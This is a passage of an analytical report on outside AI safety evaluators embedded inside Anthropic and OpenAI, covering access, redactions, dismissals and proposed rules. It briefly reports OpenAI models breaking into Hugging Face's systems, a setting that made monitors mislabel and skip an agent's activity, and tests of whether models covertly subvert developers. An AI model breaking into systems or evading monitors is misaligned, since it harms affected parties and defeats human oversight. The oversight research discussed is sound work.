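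Gyges's strongest point is about authority. Amodei had cited bank supervisors who work alongside employees as a precedent, but bank examiners can demand information by law, while METR can see only what Anthropic agrees to show it. Gyges also said the proposal looked like an attempt to evade oversight. The published terms are consistent with that motive, but also with a company wanting scrutiny that no regulator has the power to provide.

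### What METR concluded in November

METR's first major report after the pledge gives some evidence about its candour. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines whether AI is speeding up the company's own research. This matters because a developer whose models help build their successors could advance faster than outsiders can assess the risks.

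*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

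*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had told the public about this in August. Anthropic's public risk report had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read a private version, which was less definite. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated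 from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR judged that the public report had understated the acceleration. The numerical difference is small, but it is relevant to a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

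### The missing evidence

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about acceleration. It told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help competitors, and Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down. But outsiders cannot check whether every redaction was made for that reason. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

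A broad redaction right also covers more of an evaluator's findings as access deepens. An evaluator who tests a public model through an API can publish nearly everything, and others can repeat the tests, but nearly everything an evaluator learns inside the company is non-public, so the company can remove it. Even if METR reports every conclusion without softening it, people who doubt its independence get little evidence that might change their minds. When METR's team moved in, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

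Like the OCC's records of proposed findings that never reached the bank, METR's table shows where something is missing. It covers only what Anthropic removed, so it would not reveal a question that METR's staff decided not to pursue or a criticism they softened before Anthropic saw the draft.

A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reading of the redacted evidence without making that evidence public. This would be especially useful for the 80% estimate, because Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

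### Which findings depended on being there

The autumn assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, so METR was about nine weeks into its eleven weeks of work when Anthropic announced the standing team's access. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information during the assessment, although METR got more than it had expected. The assessment is therefore mostly evidence about an earlier, more limited arrangement.

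METR found that the August report understated the acceleration by comparing the public version with the private one. This finding probably embarrassed Anthropic the most, but it required the least proximity, because Anthropic could have sent the private version to an evaluator in another country.

The estimate of a doubled pace required more access, but it did not clearly require working in Anthropic's offices. METR used benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data, and the dates on which models became available to most employees. Those dates are useful because a model can speed up research inside a company long before the public hears of it. METR could have received all of this information over a secure connection. It did not try the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to.

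Conversations with staff mattered more for explaining the acceleration. METR interviewed about 15 employees, and researchers helped it interpret the internal figures. One said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. An evaluator with only these polls could have been badly misled, because people can work much faster and still have to wait for a training run.

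Some of these conversations may have gone better in person, but METR could have held them by video. The March pilot is a better argument for working on site, because it involved live security systems that a company would hesitate to open to a remote connection. Still, none of METR's published findings at Anthropic so far clearly required on-site work, although some of the redacted evidence may have.

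### How much a critical report proves

METR's November reports show that an evaluator with deep access could contradict Anthropic's public account, that Anthropic let it do so, and that METR would use its right to disclose redactions. Evaluators who had been thoroughly captured would probably have said less about the contradictions and the redactions.

But Anthropic had little reason to dislike the main conclusion. Amodei had already said that AI's growing role in building its successors was a leading reason to slow down, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Some readers might take the acceleration as a sign of Anthropic's success. The criticism of the August report was less welcome, but METR still agreed that the risk had been low.

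Suppose an evaluator is equally likely to be candid or compromised, and a candid one would publish a given finding 95% of the time. Publishing the finding is then good evidence of candour only if a compromised evaluator would probably have withheld it.

| Chance that a compromised evaluator would publish the finding | Chance that the evaluator is candid, once it has published |
|---|---|
| 90%, for a finding the developer hardly minds | 51% |
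| 70%, for a mild embarrassment | 58% |
| 10%, for a finding that could delay a major release | 90% |

In the last row, for example, candid evaluators account for 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%, of the cases in which the finding appears. METR's estimate of the acceleration belongs near the first row, and its criticism of the August report perhaps belongs near the second. METR has not yet published a finding from inside Anthropic that clearly belongs in the third.

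METR had also criticised Anthropic before it had a standing team at the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report with access to some non-public material and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. The problems included a small, poorly framed staff survey and a summary that counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

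In both the May and November reviews, METR faulted Anthropic's account but accepted that the risk was low. METR may have been right both times, but an evaluator that was comfortable criticising Anthropic's reasoning and reluctant to call a model dangerous would have written the same reviews. Only a case where the risk was high could distinguish between these explanations.

The reviews also cannot show how familiarity will affect METR's team, because by early December 2026 its six members had held their new access for only about seven weeks. That was too little time for most of them to have approved a safeguard, become friends with the people who built it, and then had to report that it had failed.

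## Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR for an independent audit of the incident, and staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days working on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom says he lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. In November, the company signed agreements with four outside groups that will work inside it for longer.

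### Six days on site

Outside evaluators have often tested only the last version of a model, shortly before its release. In September 2026, for example, Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and could read its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) on only two. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

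The investigators needed internal records and people who could explain them. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter written after their dismissal, Korbak, Wang and Balesni call the investigation unprecedented and describe close communication with the outsiders as essential to building trust. The investigators' presence on site made that communication easier.

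Six days is still very little time. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, and resident inspectors at nuclear plants said they needed one to two years to get to know a plant. The visitors probably had to rely on OpenAI's staff to tell them which records mattered. They were investigating one incident that OpenAI already knew about, and they had no standing right to search for others.

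### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They were Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later spoke of a "significant breach of trust" and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

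The three researchers deny wrongdoing, and each describes a different dispute. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. She says she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been talking to people outside OpenAI about a commitment between companies to keep advanced models monitorable. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

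Only Korbak reports that OpenAI named METR as the reason, so the claim that the company punishes people for talking to evaluators rests mainly on his account of one conversation. OpenAI also says it had established procedures, whereas Korbak and colleagues say it was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work went on. A dated copy of those policies and a list of what Korbak shared would resolve much of the dispute.

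The letter warns that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the dismissals as evidence that letting AI companies supervise themselves is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, and the researchers are defending their own conduct, so neither is neutral. Nobody seems to have surveyed OpenAI's staff. But the fear could spread even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, because employees who cannot tell which conduct led to the dismissals may avoid evaluators altogether. That would lower *d*, an evaluator's chance of finding a flaw, however candid the evaluator was.

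The case also shows a benefit of social proximity. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AISI before returning to OpenAI. Shared careers like these give evaluators contacts inside the company who understand what an outsider needs to know and want to help, though critics worry that such ties also make evaluators lenient. A developer may object that an employee shares too much information with an evaluator, and can dismiss that employee. It has no similar reason to end a friendship that makes an evaluator more sympathetic. If developers acted on this, evaluators would gradually lose their most informative contacts and be left with the friendships that bias them.

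### What OpenAI asked of its assessors

On 22 September, nine days before the news of the dismissals, OpenAI published a document on what it wanted from outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the document listed four areas for review and seven principles for the work. OpenAI wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity such as training a model. Assessors would check whether the evidence held up, whether staff had kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewarded deception. They would also test whether the company's safeguards withstood jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions.

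The document gave companies time to fix problems before assessors made them public, and it let companies request redactions. So these restrictions, at least, were not a reaction to the dismissals.

Evaluators had worked under tighter terms a year earlier. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved outside testers' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Excerpts from its contracts classed the contract terms and anything learned from an unreleased model as confidential. A tester that published a favourable result might have been unable to tell readers what restrictions it had faced.

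### The four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their inner workings.

| Evaluator | Form of the work | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, two public reports | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
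| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, one public report | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| METR | Two assessments, one of them agreed only provisionally | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the quality of its monitoring |
| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers using the company's own software | Models' internal workings, to help monitor and debug training |

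Apollo has the broadest task, which is to check four claims that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempts would be detectable. If all six people worked full time, the pilot would take about 100 person-weeks, almost four times as many as METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic.

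METR's main assessment covers a single training run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Within that run, METR chooses what to investigate. It can examine versions of the model saved during training, transcripts of its actions, and records from OpenAI's monitoring. The assessment could still be very informative, because METR is to look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed.

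Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to auditing. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the developer has much the same conflict of interest as one who hopes for a job there.

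Some evaluators have disclosed more about their terms than others. The next table combines statements from OpenAI, Apollo and Transluce with NPR's reporting on Apollo's contact with employees.

| Matter | Term | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approval | OpenAI approves each person, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest | Transluce |
| Contact with employees | Free contact only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance | Apollo |
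| Confirming what employees say | Publication needs OpenAI's formal attestation or independent evidence | Apollo |
| Redaction | OpenAI can request removal of confidential material, and the evaluator can say how this affected its conclusions | Apollo, Transluce |
| Internal-only models | No published results | Transluce |
| Conflicts of interest | Disclosures and cooling-off periods | OpenAI's general protocols |
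| Disputes | OpenAI's contact person first, then its executives and the board's safety committee | Transluce |

Transluce takes no fee, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI pays for the computing and supplies devices and a temporary workspace. Transluce can ask for more access as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. That record would be useful to outsiders, since a refusal can be informative even when the material itself stays secret.

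### Talking to employees

Apollo's terms limit how much soft information its team can pick up from staff. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who is not on the list therefore couldn't discuss a worry about a model with Apollo in any depth without OpenAI knowing about the contact. Workers at a nuclear plant can take an allegation straight to the resident inspector. Few OpenAI employees may want to use the procedure so soon after the dismissals.

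Under the attestation rule, Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This rule is defensible because an employee may be misinformed or joking, and a published remark can damage a company even if it is wrong. Apollo can also use a remark as a lead. If an engineer says that everyone ignores a certain alarm, Apollo could look for records of how staff responded to it and publish those findings without relying on the engineer. The rule does most harm where no records exist. METR's report on Anthropic described what individual researchers thought was speeding up their work and reported the results of informal staff polls. Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, METR would have needed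 Anthropic's confirmation to publish much of that.

### What the public can read

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Under Apollo's version of this term, OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is useful but hard to enforce from outside, because OpenAI can still request the removal of the confidential evidence behind such a finding.

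Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only for released models, which is a stricter limit than a redaction. Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before its release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but badly on the internal one, it could publish only the favorable results.

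Transluce will, however, give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and can take disputes to it directly. The committee can compare the full report with the published one, which would make it harder for company staff to use redactions to hide bad news from the board. Redactions could still hide bad news from outsiders, because the committee belongs to the organisation that Transluce is assessing. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter to the same committee, as one of three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI.

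OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period restricts later jobs but doesn't address existing ties. Apollo and OpenAI have jointly researched ways to train models not to scheme, and Balesni had moved from Apollo to OpenAI before the pilot began. If he had kept his job there, his former colleagues at Apollo might now be judging alignment evaluations he had worked on.

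### The promise of employee-like access

In September, Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access, but the November agreements do not provide it. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo's announcement describes its arrangement only as *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Apollo reportedly considers the terms below its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

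Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can tell the evaluators what they have missed. Slack would also be useful because it records what employees said before they knew an evaluator would ask. But access would expose many private and commercially sensitive conversations, so OpenAI has a better reason to withhold Slack than, say, a list of its tests.

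OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The point about standards is only partly convincing. The industry has not agreed on rules for this kind of work, but Transluce plans to document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and Apollo had published its own principles in September. OpenAI also did not need an outside standard to keep Altman's promise, since it could have compared an evaluator's access with that of an employee who does similar work.

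Caution is easier to defend, because an outsider with broad access is a security risk and OpenAI had little experience of hosting one for more than a few days. A company in that position might sensibly start with a narrow pilot. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, based on broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details. This plan somewhat supports OpenAI's claim that access will grow. However, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. If OpenAI still meant to provide employee-like access, this was an obvious opportunity to say so.

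### Apollo's complaint

By 4 December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about the scope of the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

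The two statements may be partly compatible. OpenAI's announcement divided Apollo's work into two stages, and "initial access" could mean that more would follow in the second. But Meinke was describing the full scope, and even for the first stage OpenAI had promised selected released and unreleased models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems. Nightingale wrote in a memo that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced, and too little to assess the four claims. Von Arx founded Nightingale, so the memo and the criticism reported by NPR come from the same group and should not count as independent opinions.

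Scope matters so much because Apollo has to judge general claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training has five parts, that a serious flaw is equally likely to arise in any of them, and that Apollo would find 90% of the flaws in any part it examined. If it examined only one part, its overall *d* would be 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. If it instead took a shallower look at all five parts and caught only 30% of flaws, *d* would be higher, at 0.3.

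A clean result from one part would also prove little. A reader who initially thought a flaw was as likely as not should still put the chance at about 45% after Apollo had examined one of the five parts closely and found nothing. If Apollo had examined all five equally closely and found nothing, the chance would fall to about 9%. Six people working for four months, however thorough, cannot make up for OpenAI showing them only one part.

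None of the four evaluators seems to have published findings from its pilot by 5 December, and Transluce's six weeks had only just begun. Apollo's complaint is nevertheless some evidence of its candour, because Apollo went public less than three weeks after announcing the pilot, while it was still negotiating with the company that controlled its access. But Apollo also wants more access for its own work, so it had a reason to complain. Like METR's reviews of Anthropic, the complaint does not show that the evaluator would be as willing to call a model dangerous.

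Chen said OpenAI was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued. Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, and considers that right essential to the pilot. If OpenAI treats using it as improper, other evaluators may hesitate to use theirs. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo still plans to publish its findings. They will be easier to interpret if Apollo states how much of the promised access it eventually received.

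## Proposed rules for evaluators who work inside AI companies

No common rules exist for evaluators who work inside a developer, which is partly why Apollo and OpenAI can argue about what access OpenAI promised. Several groups have proposed rules since September 2026. Charnock and colleagues cover most of the practical questions, including company laptops and lawsuits. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from a group of twelve research organisations. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executive of Transluce.

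Kalkar and colleagues are warier of embedding because they think it risks capture, since developers would set the terms of the evaluation. They instead want lawmakers to build a system of independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that would check AI systems against set requirements. The groups behind the three proposals overlap, as a co-author of each paper also signed the letter.

| Question | Charnock and colleagues | AI Evaluator Forum | Kalkar and colleagues |
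|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Open, but pay must not depend on findings | Open, but funding must survive a bad report | Companies, through a compulsory pooled fund |
| How many evaluators? | Several organisations where necessary | Several organisations | One accountable lead, with a separate panel for disputes |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | No rule | For each assessment, with monitoring after release |
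| What does the public see? | A detailed report at least every quarter | Findings and evidence, with limited redactions | A short structured statement and combined results |
| When does government hear? | As a last resort | No rule | When a company has to correct something |

### Access to live systems

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. If an evaluator asks for more, the developer should agree unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should give the evaluator.

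Evaluators need this flexibility because they cannot know in advance where the problems are. In the March pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single software setting made the company's systems mislabel an AI agent's activity, which made monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The investigators at OpenAI had less access. They could not query the model involved in the Hugging Face incident or look directly at infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

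If a developer built a copy of its systems for a remote evaluator to test, the evaluator could not easily check that the copy was accurate, and the real systems change all the time. This is one reason Charnock and colleagues prefer on-site work, although the evidence from banks supports deep access more strongly than it supports working on-site.

Developers worry that evaluators will take secrets to a competitor, so Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join one. They point out that evaluators might then be a smaller risk than the developer's own staff, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

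### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that this access produces useful results. An evaluator could read thousands of internal documents and still be unable to tell the public anything definite. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a company might cite the evaluators' presence as proof of safety before they had found out anything.

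Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists the four claims about subversion that Apollo is now assessing at OpenAI, and argues that a developer can continue safely only if it can make all four confidently. Evaluators would test these claims by examining versions of the model saved during training, the behaviour that training rewarded, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

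Evaluators can use a claim to decide what to look for and what would count as failure, but some claims are much easier to disprove than to verify. One of Apollo's claims is that models never attempted subversion during internal use. Suppose evaluators read 10,000 randomly chosen records of a model's work and find no attempts. Even if they would have recognised any attempt, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. If the company's models had carried out 10 million tasks, there could still have been up to about 3,000 attempts. Even very good access would leave the claim unproven, so evaluators should report the highest rate of attempts consistent with the evidence.

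Evaluators who focus on agreed claims may also miss dangers that nobody thought to include, much as bank supervisors missed the secret accounts at Credit Suisse. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before testing, explore further if needed, and report the planned and exploratory results separately. They would also make "insufficient evidence" a valid outcome, so that a company could not get a better result by withholding information. The cases from banks, nuclear plants and the FDA do not test any of these proposals.

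### Continuous presence, visits and rotation

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously because developers change their models, monitors and permissions so often that a good result soon goes out of date. Evaluators who stay can also check that a fix works and keeps working.

They see problems with every kind of temporary visit. An assessment of fixed length may end before the evaluators have finished, and the one at OpenAI took six days instead of the planned two. If visits are regularly scheduled, the company has time to prepare. If the company decides when to invite evaluators, it may choose moments when it expects a good result. Unannounced visits avoid these problems, but the company may need time to vet the visitors and set up their equipment. The FDA has not finished comparing announced and unannounced inspections, so the benefit of unannounced visits is still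 untested.

Where continuous presence is not yet possible, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic visits, with extra visits after serious incidents or major changes. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a finding apply only to a defined version and use of a system, and that evaluators be required to reassess the system when it changes. They do not ask for a permanent presence. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require an assessment every six months.

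Large banks and nuclear plants have had resident inspectors for decades, but there seems to be no good evidence on whether they work better than inspectors who visit frequently.

Charnock and colleagues accept that long stays can threaten evaluators' independence, and they discuss rotating evaluators between assessments but leave this out of their final recommendations. They note that new people would have to learn the developer's systems and that evaluators may not have enough staff. The evidence on rotation is mixed. Inspectors seem to miss more when they return to the same restaurant or device plant, but Italian companies' accounts got worse after a change of audit firm.

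Alternatively, colleagues who do not work at the developer could periodically review the embedded team's findings. The NRC's managers do something similar for resident inspectors. These reviews should help with candour (*r*), because a reviewer can compare the team's notes with the draft report. They would help less with detection (*d*), because a reviewer in another office cannot see what the team has stopped noticing.

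### Who pays and who chooses

The Forum's letter says evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer and should refuse any payment that depends on their findings. Charnock and colleagues agree. Accenture's large business with Anthropic seems to break the first rule.

Nonprofit evaluators have different policies on fees. METR took no fee for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, and Transluce takes none for its work at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo generally charges its clients market rates. Apollo does not accept separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from that organisation's evaluation. Fees help an evaluator hire staff, but an unhappy client can choose a different evaluator next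 time.

Kalkar and colleagues regard letting AI companies choose their own evaluators as the main problem. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating could go to another agency. Under their proposal, the law would make AI companies pay into a fund, and an administrator independent of both companies and evaluators would assign and pay the evaluators. Evaluators could not sell the companies advice on fixing the problems they found. US drug companies already pay fees that support the FDA's reviews of their products.

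The law matters because a voluntary fund depends on its donor. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on users' content, but the board still needs Meta to add money to the trust. The Gujarat experiment supports a pooled fund with random assignment, at least when combined with repeat measurements.

### One evaluator or several

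In its letter, the Forum asks developers to host several organisations and let them explain where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. Kalkar and colleagues prefer one lead organisation that could bring in specialists but would remain accountable. They would also set aside money for repeat tests that neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto.

How much a second evaluator adds depends on whether they miss the same flaws as the first. Suppose each finds 60% of serious flaws. If their misses are unrelated, together they find 84%, because both miss only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If they have the same blind spots, the second adds nothing. A second evaluator who trained with the first and worries about the same dangers would probably miss most of the same flaws. The NRC sends specialists to plants that already have resident inspectors, which gives some support for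 combining different kinds of inspector.

Kalkar and colleagues also suggest hiding simulated cases in evaluators' ordinary work, an idea they take from proficiency tests in forensic science. This would measure *d* directly, because whoever planted a flaw would know whether the evaluator found it. Inside a developer, a few employees would have to help and keep the secret from the evaluators.

### What evaluators can publish

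Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. This matches the default timetable in California law for developers' own summaries of risks from internal AI use. The reports would explain the evidence and list any recommendations the company had not yet followed. The company would publish a response that gives its reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

The evaluator would have the final say over the text. The Forum's letter would let the developer redact only within a time limit and only for purposes such as security, privacy and intellectual property. OpenAI had a broader right earlier, when METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident. It could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the work and its terms.

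Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned that the assessment took place. The clause might persuade more companies to take part, but they do not recommend it. A developer could use it to withhold the worst reports, and readers would then learn less from the favourable reports that were published.

Kalkar and colleagues would give the public much less detail and send the full report to the company and to the body that licenses evaluators. That body could tell if the public statement was softer than the full report, but outsiders would have to trust it to check. The NRC publishes its inspection reports and US bank regulators mostly do not, but nobody seems to have measured how publication affects inspectors' candour. Quarterly reports and narrow redaction rights are also untested.

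### When to tell the board or the government

METR's report on the March pilot described no formal procedure for handling a serious finding that Anthropic refused to act on. METR did not need one for one monitoring bug, which Anthropic fixed less than 24 hours after METR found it. For future assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators send findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then take serious or unresolved ones to the board or another oversight body.

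They would involve government only in particularly serious cases where the company's own oversight had failed, and they treat this as a later extension of their basic scheme. They worry that companies may refuse to host evaluators who can report them to the authorities. The Forum's letter asks for prompt and unfiltered contact with boards but does not mention reporting to government. Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, the regulator or a court would get the full report whenever a company had to correct something.

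A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would set a much higher threshold for government action. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage.

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work for the government, so their experience does not show when a private evaluator should contact officials. The delayed shutdown at Davis-Besse shows that telling them may not be enough. Charnock and colleagues also propose protecting individual evaluators who go to the authorities on their own, including from retaliation by their employer.

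### The people and money behind the evaluators

The proposals mostly regulate contracts and conduct. But Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the problem is how closely evaluators, developers and funders are connected. Billionaires invest in AI companies and give to charities that fund the evaluators, and people move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators.

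One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who leads the evaluation group Guidelight and signed the Forum's letter. Hedley was previously a policy adviser at OpenAI and ran an AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, one of the charities in this network. Another example is a METR board member who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. That tie is between two evaluators, so it is relevant to whether they would check each other. Bak-Coleman mapped these connections with a lot of help from AI and invites corrections. He acknowledges a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

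People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Five days after that post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) described cases that the standard's checklist had missed or would allow.

| Evaluation | Tie | Gap in AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | One evaluator was in talks about a job at Anthropic | It asks only about simultaneous employment |
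| METR's May report covering OpenAI and others | A contributor had left OpenAI for METR | It does not ask about recent employment |
| Transluce's study of models including GPT-4o | A co-author had been a consultant to OpenAI | It does not ask about past consulting |
| Goodfire's work inside OpenAI | Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 | It requires disclosure of a rival's stake but does not bar a rival's control |

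Other fields have stricter rules. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Two US heart associations let experts with ties to a competing drug company discuss a medical guideline, but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

### What a reasonable outsider would think

Bak-Coleman quotes METR's own test for conflicts of interest. Under this test, METR should write down the full details of any potential conflict among the staff working on an assessment, then ask whether publishing them would make "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" trust the assessment materially less.

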